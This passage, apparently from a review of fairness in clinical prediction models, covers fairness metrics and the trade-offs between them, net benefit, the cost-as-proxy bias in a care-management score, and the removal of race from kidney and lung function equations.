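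Choosing *d* is difficult. A distance based on chest pain would put a man with chest pain far from a woman with nausea and back pain, even if both were having a heart attack, which would allow a model to treat them differently. Dwork and colleagues want the distance to be public, and suggest that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it. Few people in medicine have taken up the idea, and only two of the 63 metrics that Matos and colleagues found compare individuals.

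### Why a model cannot satisfy all of them

The clinic's test has equal error rates and unequal predictive values. Arithmetic connects these quantities, as a short derivation shows. Take a group of *n* people with prevalence *p*:

- The test flags *np* × sensitivity of the ill people. These are the true positives, TP.
- Since PPV = TP / (TP + FP), the number of false positives is FP = TP × (1 − PPV) / PPV.
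- There are *n*(1 − *p*) people who are well, so the false positive rate is FPR = FP / (*n*(1 − *p*)).

Putting these together gives

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × sensitivity

The false positive rate is 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.10 for group 1 and 0.111 × 1.125 × 0.8 = 0.10 for group 2. Suppose the clinic wants a positive predictive value of 67% in group 2 as well, which makes the middle factor 0.5. The false positive rate then has to fall to 4.4% if sensitivity stays at 80%, because keeping it at 10% would require a sensitivity of 180%, which is impossible.

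*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used this identity to explain a dispute over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica had shown that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have received a high-risk score. The score's developer replied that the high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the Florida data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a score with equal predictive values had to have unequal error rates.

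Chouldechova showed that when prevalence differs between two groups, a useful yes-or-no test cannot have the same positive predictive value, sensitivity and false positive rate in both. Any two of the three can be equal. The exception is a test with no false positives, which has a positive predictive value of 100% in every group.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can meet three fairness conditions at once only if it predicts perfectly or the two groups have the same prevalence. The conditions are that the score is calibrated within each group, that ill people have the same average score in both groups, and that well people have the same average score in both groups.

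Let *p* be the prevalence of the illness in a group, *a* the average score of its ill members and *b* the average score of its well members. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to its prevalence, so *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* = *p*, which rearranges to *b* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *a*). If two groups have the same *a* and *b* but different *p*, then *a* must be 1 and *b* must be 0, which is perfect prediction.

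Calibrated scores can have equal error rates across groups, although people often merge the two results into the claim that they cannot. Suppose the clinic reports each test result as a risk, so that a positive result becomes 67% in group 1 and 47% in group 2, and a negative result becomes 5% and 2%. These scores are calibrated within each group. With a threshold of 20%, sensitivity is still 80% and the false positive rate still 10% in both groups. The scores fail the condition on average scores, because ill people average 54% in group 1 and 38% in group 2.

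In practice, requirements allow a margin, which makes both results less restrictive. Kleinberg and colleagues show that a score can nearly meet their three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or prevalence is nearly equal. When groups have similar prevalence, the conflict can therefore be small. If 18% of group 2 were ill, for example, its positive predictive value would be 64%, within five points of group 1's. With rare diseases, however, a margin in percentage points can hide a large relative difference. If prevalence were 0.2% in one group and 0.1% in the other, the same test would have predictive values of 1.6% and 0.8%. The gap is only 0.8 percentage points, but a flagged person in the higher-prevalence group is twice as likely to be ill.

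Neither result depends on using a computer. Kleinberg and colleagues note that human decision-makers' risk estimates are open to the same criticisms.

### Net benefit and the consequences for patients

The theorems show that someone has to choose between the definitions, but do not help with the choice. One approach is to work out what each error does to patients. Net benefit does this with the formula

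net benefit = TP/*n* − FP/*n* × *t*/(1 − *t*)

where *t* is the risk at which treating a patient and not treating them are equally good. At that risk, the expected gain from treating someone who is ill equals the expected harm from treating someone who is well, so one false positive cancels out *t*/(1 − *t*) of a true positive. A doctor who orders biopsies at a risk of 10% but not below it accepts nine needless biopsies for each cancer found. The formula is old, and *Implementation of a net benefit parameter in ROC curve decision thresholds* traces it to a paper that Peirce published in 1884.

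If a positive test leads to a harmless scan that is worth doing when the risk of disease is at least 20%, each false positive counts a quarter as much as a true positive. Net benefit is then 0.14 in group 1, equivalent to finding 14 ill people per 100 tested with no false positives, and about 0.06 in group 2. If a positive test leads instead to a toxic drug that is worth giving only when the risk is at least 50%, net benefit is 0.08 in group 1 and −0.01 in group 2, so the test does group 2 more harm than good even though its error rates are the same in both groups.

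*Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* derives the general rule that net benefit is above zero exactly when the share of flagged people who are ill (the predictive value) exceeds the treatment threshold *t*. In group 2 that share is 47%, just short of the 50% threshold. For these patients, how the predictive value compares with the threshold therefore matters more than how it compares with group 1's.

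Stephen Pfohl and his co-authors have argued for some years that clinical consequences should guide the choice of metric. In *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (2020), Pfohl, Agata Foryciarz and Nigam Shah recommend auditing clinical models with fairness metrics only where the results can be interpreted in terms of the intervention the model enables. In 2022, Pfohl and colleagues compared building fairness into a model's training with training it normally and then adjusting the thresholds, and they preferred the second approach. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a review that covers the comparison, quotes their finding that fairness terms in training "typically do not improve model performance or confer greater net benefit".

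Thinking about consequences also helps to decide the risk threshold at which to measure fairness. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* compared error rates between racial groups at a threshold of only 5%, because high sensitivity is critical when doctors watch for a returning cancer. *Preparing for the bedside*, a study of a model that predicts postpartum depression, reports a net benefit below zero at a threshold of around 20% and above zero at 30%, 40% and 50%, so equal sensitivity between groups at 20% would have been of little use.

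Plain net benefit does not work well for comparing groups with each other. A policy of treating nobody scores zero in every group, although it does more damage where the disease is more common. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, therefore start from the share of a group that is free of the disease and add the benefit of the model:

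subgroup net benefit = 1 − *p* + λ × net benefit

The suggested value of λ is the proportion by which treatment reduces the risk of the bad outcome. If the clinic's scan leads to a treatment that halves that risk, group 1 rises from 0.80 to 0.87 and group 2 from 0.90 to 0.93. By this measure, the test narrows the health gap from 10 points to about 6, even though it fails predictive parity.

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues measured subgroup net benefit using data from 477,558 participants in the UK Biobank health study. They used a model to select people with at least a 15% risk of developing type 2 diabetes within five years for a lifestyle programme. Without any programme, net benefit was 9,380 per 10,000 for Asian participants and 9,801 for white participants. With the model, it rose to 9,435 and 9,808, narrowing the gap by 48. Enrolling a random 5% of participants also narrowed the gap,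 by 25, but did so by harming both groups through false positives.

When resources are scarce, maximizing total benefit again conflicts with giving priority to the worse off. In a second model, for lung cancer screening, the health service could scan only 3% of people. Among the best available policies, the one that did most for the most deprived fifth of participants increased that group's benefit by 4.2 per 10,000 compared with the policy that had the greatest total benefit, but reduced the overall benefit by 0.8 per 10,000. Many people would accept that trade-off, but the formula does not require it.

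Of the 63 metrics, Matos and colleagues classed only subgroup net benefit as a measure of clinical usefulness, and they want more evidence on how it behaves. Calculating it requires values for *t* and λ, and patients may disagree about how many needless biopsies are worth one early diagnosis. Developers can report results for a range of values, as the lung committee did with its weights. *Optimizing for the decision not the prediction* (Gorgels, Barreñada and colleagues, 2026) builds the threshold into training by having the model maximise a smoothed version of net benefit.

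### What a gap between groups can mean

Subgroup results can differ even when a model's predictions are equally well calibrated for each group, so a difference is not necessarily a defect in the model. At a threshold of 50%, the model in the nursing programme described earlier had a sensitivity of 60%. Suppose it also scores 200 patients from another town, and its predictions are just as well calibrated there. It puts 8 of them at a risk of 75% (compared with 40 before), 92 at 25% and 100 at 5%. Of this second group, 34 patients end up in hospital and the model flags 6 of them, a sensitivity of 18%. Sensitivity is lower in the second town because most of its admissions come from patients at moderate risk, who fall below the threshold.

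Gaps like this are normal, according to Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. They show mathematically that even the best possible model for every group will generally perform differently across groups whose health differs. Collecting more data, or more representative data, does not remove the gaps. What to expect depends on how the groups differ:

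- One group may have more of a risk factor, such as old age, that carries the same risk in everyone.
- The same risk factors may carry different risks because of something missing from the records, such as damp housing.
- The disease may be more common in one group but look the same in everyone who has it. The clinic's two groups are like this, which is why their error rates match and their predictive values do not.
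- The disease may be equally common but look different, as a rash does on darker skin.

Pfohl and colleagues propose adding a check to the usual subgroup evaluation. The analyst reweights the whole population to match the subgroup's mix of, for example, ages and diagnoses, then compares the model's performance on the two. If the performance gap disappears, the difference in mix explains it. Otherwise, the analyst has to look for another cause, such as symptoms the model does not recognise in that subgroup.

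An explained gap is not necessarily acceptable. A model that fits elderly patients badly could pass the check for a mostly elderly group because it performs just as badly on elderly people elsewhere. The check also cannot detect patients missing from the data, such as those who never reached a hospital, unless the analyst makes assumptions about why they are missing. The experiments used simulations and US census data on income and insurance, so the method still needs testing on clinical records. The argument also assumes that accurate prediction serves every group, which is less plausible when places are scarce or the target is biased.

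This analysis complicates attempts to give models a simple pass or fail. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a scheme and applies it to seven health data sets. One of its tests compares groups by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random ill patient above a random healthy one. On records from 130 US hospitals, the gap between groups was 0.262, and the model clearly failed. Other types of model failed too, and Bellibatlu and colleagues conclude that the cause is in the data. If so, failing the test is a good reason to investigate but doesn't prove that a different model would treat patients better. In the same data set, moving the threshold changed the decision for up to 49% of patients, so a fairness result at one threshold may not hold at another.

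### Enforcing a metric

Developers can enforce a fairness metric during training, by penalising differences between groups, or afterwards, by adjusting the model's output. Hardt and colleagues worked out the second method. Setting a different threshold for each group is enough to achieve equal opportunity, but it may be unlawful in some settings. Equalized odds can require more drastic adjustments.

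Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 90% in group A and 70% in group B, with a false positive rate of 10% in both. Adjusting the output cannot supply information about group B that the model lacks. To equalize the odds without more false alarms, the clinic has to lower group A's sensitivity to 70%, which doesn't help anyone in group B. The clinic could do this by ignoring a random 22.5% of group A's positive results and treating a random 2.5% of its negative results as positive.

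Hardt and colleagues see this as an advantage because their criterion moves the burden of poor prediction from the disadvantaged group to the decision-maker, who then has a reason to collect better data. That makes sense for a bank, which loses money when its predictions get worse. But in a clinic, much of the harm would fall on the patients in group A whose disease went unnoticed, which is the levelling down that Parfit objected to.

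Penalising unfairness between groups during training has had mixed results. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite the 2020 study by Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah as evidence that it makes a model perform worse within those groups. Results have been better in medical imaging. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, using the convolutional networks that were then standard. They trained some models in the ordinary way. For others, they gave more weight to groups with little data or poor results, or trained the network to discard information about age, sex or race. They then compared how often the models missed disease in different groups.

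The ordinary models had large gaps between patient groups. For an enlarged heart, the share of missed cases differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Several of the corrective methods closed this gap with little change in overall AUC or in the AUC of the worst-served group, so the models could still rank patients. However, the gap can close because the models miss fewer cases in one group or because they miss more in the other, and a stable AUC does not show which happened.

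Among models that identify X-rays with no disease, those with smaller gaps in error rates between groups had larger gaps in calibration, with a correlation of −0.85 for age and −0.64 for race. The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues gives reason to expect this kind of conflict. A hospital using such a model would have more equal error rates but less reason to trust that a given score means the same thing for all patients.

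Matos and colleagues suggest aiming instead for a minimum acceptable performance for every group. A developer cannot meet a minimum by making the model worse for the group it serves best. The minimum still has to be chosen, and a gap between groups that meet it may still matter. Matos and colleagues point out that an AUC of 0.90 in one group and 0.80 in another may have very different clinical implications from 0.70 and 0.60, although the difference is the same.

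### Moving a model to another hospital

Yang and colleagues then tested the Boston models on X-rays from other places, including California, Spain and Vietnam. Models that did well overall in Boston generally did well elsewhere, but the same was not true of fairness. In five of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient characteristic they examined, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more the relationship was only weakly positive.

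*The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, preprint) traces how a gap in error rates opened between women and men. A model trained on images from Stanford wrongly cleared ill women and ill men at almost the same rate there. On images from Boston, the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women but only 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points. A fairness test at Stanford would not have predicted this gap.

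A developer who cannot test at the new hospital can still choose between models. Across 42 external comparisons, choosing the model whose internal representation of the image contained the least information about the patient's age, sex or race led to smaller gaps, on average, than choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston. The researchers caution against using this approach everywhere, since some characteristics are causes of disease, as sex is for breast cancer. The evidence on race is also more limited, because only two of the six X-ray collections recorded it.

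Later work confirms that models can perform worse at new sites, though most of the figures are for all patients combined. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, reports that models lost up to 24% in specificity (the share of people without a disease whom the model correctly does not flag) at outside hospitals. Bellibatlu and colleagues describe a 2025 study of a model that predicts severe bleeding after childbirth. Its AUC was only 0.60 (0.50 is chance) across 87,662 deliveries at new sites, and refitting the model to local data raised the AUC to 0.75.

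Refitting in effect produces a new model, so the hospital has to measure the gaps between groups again. It also cannot assume that a good result will last. Matos and colleagues warn of "fairness drift," in which a model's performance declines as patients and medical practice change, and the groups that benefited least at the start may be the first to lose out.

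## What a model predicts and which patient characteristics it uses

Developers choose the outcome a model predicts (the target) and the patient characteristics it may use (the inputs) before anyone measures its fairness. Either choice can favour one group over another. Most fairness metrics compare the model's predictions with the recorded outcome, so they are only as reliable as that record.

### Cost as a proxy for need

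Many US health systems run programmes like the nursing example for patients with complex illnesses, and buy software to pick the patients. Outsiders can rarely inspect this software. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product, using its inputs, scores and target, along with records of what happened to the patients afterwards. It covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

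The software predicted what each patient's care would cost the next year from a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, drugs and past costs but not race. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile for the programme. It asked primary care doctors to consider enrolling their patients above the 55th.

The score was calibrated for its target, cost, in both Black and White patients, so it was fair by that measure. Patients with the same score went on to cost about the same: $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients at the median, and $35,541 and $34,059 in the top 5%. But the score was badly calibrated for illness. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, 26% more than White patients, who had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function than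 White patients with the same score.

Both results hold because the health system spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Black patients had fewer operations and specialist appointments but more emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes, such as poor transport, jobs and childcare that conflict with appointments, doctors' perceptions of Black patients, and mistrust. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor. Whatever the causes, a model that predicts cost well will tend to rank a Black patient below an equally ill White one, and making its cost predictions more accurate will not correct this.

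The researchers then trained three models of their own on the same data and inputs, again without race, and varied only the target. They looked at the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| Target | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
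| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the model's target from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The model became better at finding ill patients but somewhat worse at finding expensive ones.

A larger rise in the same study, from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a separate simulation. The researchers replaced healthier White patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. They used illnesses recorded in the year the score was supposed to predict, which no hospital would have had in advance. The simulation therefore measures the size of the disparity, while the 26.7% is closer to what a hospital could get from a new model.

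Doctors made most of the enrolment decisions, so they could have corrected the score, but they corrected little. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Among patients with similar scores, picking at random would have made this share 18.3%, and picking those with the most predicted illnesses would have made it 26.9%.

Cost was a defensible target. Insurers record it precisely, the programme was partly meant to save money, and a Society of Actuaries comparison of ten such products used cost to judge their accuracy. However, Obermeyer and colleagues point out that these programmes do not reduce spending overall. They mainly prevent medical crises, which is a reason to predict illness or avoidable costs instead. A count of chronic conditions has the same weakness as hospital admissions in the nursing example, since it misses illness in patients who rarely see a doctor. Health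 systems also assume that the sickest patients gain the most from such a programme, which is false for patients whose illness no nurse can slow.

### What happened to the cost score

The software's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients and confirmed the problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758, without a special fairness technique or a new kind of model. The researchers offered other developers free help, according to NIHCM's *Research Insights*. Healthcare Innovation's *Why Are Biases Prevalent in Algorithms* reports that Ziad Obermeyer later worked with several state attorneys general.

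In public the manufacturer was more defensive. Omar recounts in *Unabashed Bias* that the company praised the score's accuracy for its original purpose and urged hospitals to ensure that underserved patients got effective care. This made hospitals responsible even though they could not see how the score worked. Cost is also still used as a prediction target. A registry entry for a University of California, Los Angeles trial of complex care management, reproduced by Syfrah, lists high predicted cost over the next 12 months as a condition for taking part.

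*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* calls the problem label bias and asks reviewers whether the target is "an appropriate proxy for patient health care outcomes or needs". Two reviewers could answer this question differently. A hospital could turn it into a requirement by specifying a second measure, for example: "Among patients with the same score, the average number of chronic illnesses shall not differ by more than 10% between racial groups." The commercial score would have failed this requirement because the difference was 26%.

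### Knee pain that X-ray grades did not explain

Spending on a patient reflects the care the health system provided. Similarly, a radiologist's report records what the radiologist saw, and many image-reading models learn to reproduce such reports, including any oversights.

Black patients with osteoarthritis of the knee report more pain than White patients whose X-rays get the same severity grade. The extra pain may come from outside the knee, for instance from stress, or from something in the knee that the grade misses. The standard grading scale dates from 1957 and was developed in White British populations.

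Emma Pierson and colleagues tested the second explanation in 2021 by training a neural network to predict the patient's own pain score from the X-ray, so that it could pick up signs of damage outside the standard grade. The data, described in the review *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research*, came from a long-running US study of people aged 45 to 79 with osteoarthritis or at high risk of it. The team trained the network on 2,877 people and tested it on another 1,295. The radiologists' grade accounted for only 9% of the gap in average pain between Black patients and others, compared with 43% for the network's measure of severity. The network's measure also narrowed gaps by income and education.

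Much of the unexplained pain therefore seems to have a visible source in the joint. This matters for treatment because surgeons consider severity when deciding whom to offer a knee replacement. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, a philosophical case study, treats the network as a new kind of project because its makers built it to remedy a disparity.

The result calls for caution because the network's output does not show what it detects, and more than half of the racial gap remains. Neural networks can also recognise race from X-rays, so a network could narrow the gap by predicting more pain for Black patients in general, without detecting anything wrong in a particular knee. One way to rule this out is to test whether it correctly predicts which of a patient's two knees hurts more, because race is the same for both.

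### The argument for removing race from clinical equations

Long before machine learning, clinicians used race as an input in short equations that anyone could read. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of medical specialties and institutions have moved away from tools that use race. The equation for kidney function is the best-documented case.

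Healthy kidneys clear creatinine, a waste product of muscle, from the blood. Laboratories measure creatinine levels and use them to calculate an estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), the volume of blood the kidneys filter per minute, adjusted for body size. A lower eGFR means worse kidney function. In the US, patients can start accumulating waiting time for a transplant once their eGFR falls to 20.

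From 1999 the standard equations raised the eGFR result for Black patients, and the version published in 2009 multiplied it by 1.159. If two patients of the same age and sex have the same blood test result and an unadjusted eGFR of 18, the one recorded as White qualifies. The one recorded as Black has a result of 18 × 1.159 = 20.9 and does not qualify until the unadjusted figure falls to 20 / 1.159, or about 17.3. DocWire News' *Waitlist Eligibility and Racial Disparities in Access to Kidney Transplantation* describes a study that used the speed of patients' decline to estimate a median potential delay of half a year.

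The argument for removing race has five premises:

1. Race is a social category and a poor guide to biology. Harvard Medical School's *Analysis forecasts effects of new race-free kidney-function testing* calls it a "highly unreliable" predictor of biological variation.
2. The evidence for the adjustment was weak. The original studies included few Black participants, and HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates* recounts that researchers attributed the higher creatinine they found to greater muscle mass, a stereotype.
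3. An average difference between groups is not a fact about the patient in the room, who may have ancestors from several continents or little muscle.
4. The adjustment delays care for people who are already worse off. Black Americans are over three times as likely as White Americans to have kidney failure, and less likely to get a transplant.
5. Doctors can estimate kidney function well enough without it.

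The first premise is not enough by itself, because a social category can still be predictive. A postcode is not biological, but it is a good predictor of a person's exposure to air pollution. The third premise would also be a reason to exclude age and sex, which the race-free equation still uses. Its supporters can reply that sex has a closer and better-understood connection with muscle mass than race does, but that is a difference of degree and does not settle how to treat transgender patients. The argument therefore depends mostly on the last two premises, which are empirical and may be true of one equation but false of another.

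### Accuracy and unequal harm

Defenders of the race term said it made estimates more accurate. According to Healio's *Black patients coded non-Black in GFR estimation wait-listed earlier for kidney transplant* (2021), it was meant to increase precision and reduce statistical bias. In 2021, Lesley Inker and colleagues, who developed the race-free equation, compared several equations with direct measurements of kidney function. The table gives the median error in eGFR units.

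| Equation | Black patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 equation with the race term | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009 equation with the race term deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021 equation, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

Deleting the race term from the old equation nearly doubled the size of the error for Black patients and reversed its direction. Refitting the equation without race reduced that error but increased the error for everyone else, so the two groups' errors are now about equal in size and opposite in direction. Defenders of the race term were right that total error is smaller with race included, but the old equation wasn't very accurate for Black patients either.

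Whether that is an improvement depends on the harm each error causes. An overestimate delays referral to a specialist and a place on the transplant list. An underestimate can lead a doctor to cut a dose of chemotherapy or withhold a diabetes drug, and can stop a healthy person from donating a kidney. Consumer Reports cites a study of more than 56,000 people in the Boston area, which found that removing the adjustment would have moved one-third of Black patients with kidney disease to a more severe stage. Many of them would get earlier treatment, but some would get a diagnosis or a dose reduction they did not need.

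There is less evidence that removing race from the equation improves health than that it leads to earlier listing. An equation affects the course of the disease only if someone acts on the result. In the cohort that Healio describes, Black patients whose records coded them as non-Black joined the waiting list sooner, but the time until they needed dialysis or a transplant did not change.

A more accurate estimate of kidney function does not necessarily make access to transplants more equal. Adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, makes the race-free estimate more accurate and reduces the difference in error between racial groups. But in UCSF's *For Black patients, nixing 'race adjustment' may improve kidney transplant odds*, the nephrologist Elaine Ku reports that the two-marker equation still left racial differences in the waiting time patients could collect before dialysis. The less accurate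 creatinine equation may reduce those differences the most. One likely reason the differences remain is that kidney disease seems to progress faster in Black patients, so they have less time between reaching the cutoff and starting dialysis even when their kidney function is measured correctly. An earlier study by Ku found that listing Black patients at a slightly higher level of kidney function might make access more equal, though this would mean using race in the threshold instead of in the equation.

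### The US ban and the restored waiting time

The National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended the race-free equation in 2021. On 27 July 2022, OPTN prohibited transplant programmes from using estimates with a race term to list patients. Over the following six months, OPTN found no large change in transplants or in the number of Black candidates joining the list, which was 6,605 before the ban and 6,629 after it. One reason is that the ban applied only to new registrations. *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* points out that it did not help Black patients already on the list whose waiting time had started late.

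In a separate measure, OPTN required every kidney programme from 5 January 2023 to search its list for Black candidates whom the old equation had held back, and to backdate their waiting time. Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues published an evaluation in March 2026. According to HealthDay's *Wait Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants* (2026), 21,119 candidates had gained a median of 1.7 years by June 2025, and 51,061 years in total. The median is longer than the half-year delay estimated from blood tests, perhaps because the credit runs from the first qualifying test and many patients joined the list long after that.

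The evaluation compared the level and trend of transplant rates before and after the policy. Among Black candidates, the rate rose by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings when the policy began, then fell by 0.10 a month. Among other candidates, the initial rise of 0.6 was not significant, and the rate then fell by the same amount each month. The later decline therefore does not indicate that the policy stopped working for Black patients in particular.

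A kidney that goes to one patient cannot go to another, so the extra transplants for Black candidates could have meant fewer for everyone else. Black candidates made up 31% of those studied. If all their extra transplants had used kidneys that other candidates would have received, the rate among those others would have dropped by about 2.4 per 1,000 listings, but the estimated change was a small rise. In a commentary quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026), L. Ebony Boulware of Wake Forest University concludes that the policy did not harm people of other races. However, the overall transplant rate was growing during the study, which could have hidden a modest loss. The transplant rate also remained highest for White patients.

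The remedy reached fewer than one in three Black candidates, and 7,484 of those who received waiting-time credit had a transplant by June 2025. Some patients had no record of declining kidney function because they first learned of their disease when they needed emergency dialysis, and others' records had gone missing. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports that 274 Black patients at one hospital were eligible, 109 received credit, and 104 lacked the required laboratory documents. Patients who had patchy care are the least likely to have these documents, so the remedy tends to compensate those who had better access to care. Boston Medical Center's *New study finds early success in a nationwide intervention* adds that transplant centres varied in how consistently they applied the remedy.

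OPTN tightened the rules in September 2025. Programmes now need a written procedure for searching old records and must tell every candidate whether they found any evidence (Poff, 2025, *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements*). No such rule applies outside transplantation, and *From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026) reports that health systems have adopted the race-free equation unevenly. In June 2026 the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and several pharmacy organisations called for using the equation in decisions about medicines too.

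OPTN also removed race from the index it uses to rate donated kidneys. The old index rated kidneys lower if the donor was Black. The revised index, in force since late 2024, leaves out hepatitis C as well. *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile* reports that surgeons transplanted 66.9% of the kidneys recovered from Black donors under the old index and 71.5% under the new one, while the figure for other donors rose from 70.1% to 72.1%.

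The share of Black donors' kidneys that were used fell in all four quality bands, for example from 78.9% to 72.6% in the second-worst. The overall share could still rise because the new index moved many of these kidneys into better bands, where surgeons use a larger share. The number in the worst band fell from 1,519 to 770. An analyst who compared only kidneys in the same band would have concluded that the new index reduced the use of Black donors' kidneys, so a subgroup evaluation of a new score also has to compare the totals.

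### Lung function: gains and losses from one change

A lung function test measures how much air a person can breathe out, and doctors compare the result with the volume expected for someone of the same age, sex and height. Older equations for calculating the expected volume also lowered it for Black patients, typically by 10% to 15%. This adjustment has an ugly history, since defenders of slavery had cited racial differences in lung capacity to justify slavery. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* describes how a panel appointed by the American Thoracic Society decided in 2023 that interpreting the tests should no longer involve race or ethnicity.

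The race-neutral equations use a single expected value based on data from all groups, which lies between the old values. For example, the old equation might give an expected volume of 4.0 litres for a White man and 3.4 for a Black man of the same age and height, while the new one gives 3.7 for both. For simplicity, this example counts anything below 80% of the expected volume as impaired. A Black man who breathes out 2.8 litres goes from 82% to 76% and is newly classed as impaired. A White man who breathes out 3.0 litres goes from 75% to 81% and is no longer classed as impaired.

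Researchers applied both sets of equations to data from 369,077 people and projected the effects of the switch for the US in 2024. It could change whether 12.5 million people count as having impaired breathing. Diagnoses of impairment without blocked airways could rise by 141% among Black people and fall by 69% among White people. Yearly disability payments could increase by more than $1 billion for Black veterans and decrease by $0.5 billion for White veterans.

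The equations predicted symptoms, use of health care and death almost equally well, with differences of about 0.01 or less on a measure similar to AUC, so accuracy is little help in choosing between them. Supporters of the change argue that the old equations treated damage from pollution, poverty and dangerous work as normal for Black people. This argument is strong when a diagnosis leads to treatment or compensation.

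But a diagnosis of impaired lungs can also disqualify someone from working as a firefighter, or lead a surgeon to decide that removing a tumour is too risky. In the same projection, eligibility for certain jobs could change for 2.28 million people. A Black patient with early lung cancer might therefore qualify for a disability payment but be refused an operation because of one revised number. The unequal harm comes largely from using a single cutoff for decisions with opposite consequences. A surgeon can reduce it by also testing how well the patient copes with exercise, which is more directly related to whether the patient would survive the operation.

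### Why deleting race does not blind a model

Removing the race term from a kidney equation removes race from the calculation, because only creatinine, age and sex are left. A model with hundreds of inputs can still produce racial disparities without a race term. The cost-based score, for example, had no race input but ranked Black patients below equally ill White patients.

*The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) discusses "fairness through unawareness", the practice of deleting sensitive data. Most of the remaining data are still correlated with what was deleted, so developers must choose between removing nearly everything and keeping biased data. In the nursing programme, a patient's address, type of insurance and missed appointments might together indicate race fairly well, but the hospital could hardly predict admissions if it removed all three.

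Medical images also contain information about a patient's race. Judy Gichoya and colleagues reported in 2022 that neural networks could identify patients' self-reported race from X-rays with an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99, from chest CT scans with 0.87 to 0.96, and from mammograms with 0.81. Radiologists cannot do this by eye. Body mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55 and breast density 0.61, so neither explains much of the networks' performance. The networks could still identify race in badly degraded images. Nobody has fully explained which features they use, so a developer cannot simply crop or blur those features out.

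A network's ability to recognise race does not prove that a diagnostic model relies on it. It is still some reason for concern, because in a study by Yang and colleagues, the X-ray models that encoded less demographic information tended to be fairer at new hospitals. The lack of a race column in the training data is no evidence that a model does not use race.

Kusner and Loftus propose a stricter test, counterfactual fairness. A model passes if it would have given a person the same output had that person belonged to another group and had everything influenced by group membership changed accordingly. The test requires a diagram of what causes what, and they acknowledge that one usually cannot tell from data alone which diagram is right.

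The test suits visa applications, the original example, better than medicine. Suppose a Black patient has asthma because discriminatory housing policy left her family living beside a motorway. Had she been White, she might have had healthy lungs. A model that gave her the same risk score in both cases would have to disregard the asthma she has. Courts and banks may have good reason to discount the effects of past injustice on a person's record, but a hospital has to treat its effects on a patient's health.

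### The case for and against ignoring protected characteristics

A rule against using race is simple to state and easy to check in a short equation. It prevents developers from writing a racial stereotype into a formula, as happened with muscle mass, and doctors don't have to assign patients of mixed ancestry to a single category. It also avoids some legal risk, since courts tend to be more suspicious of explicit racial inputs than of neutral ones. These are good reasons to demand a strong justification for a race term, especially one that leads to less care for a disadvantaged group.

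However, ignoring race can make predictions worse for the people the rule is meant to protect. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* compared models with and without race. Including it lowered the share of recurrences missed among Hispanic patients from 12.0% to 9.2%, but raised the share missed among White patients from 3.1% to 7.9%. Most of the narrowing between the groups therefore came from worse results for White patients, so the example partly supports both including race and leaving it out. The percentages are also imprecise because the groups were small.

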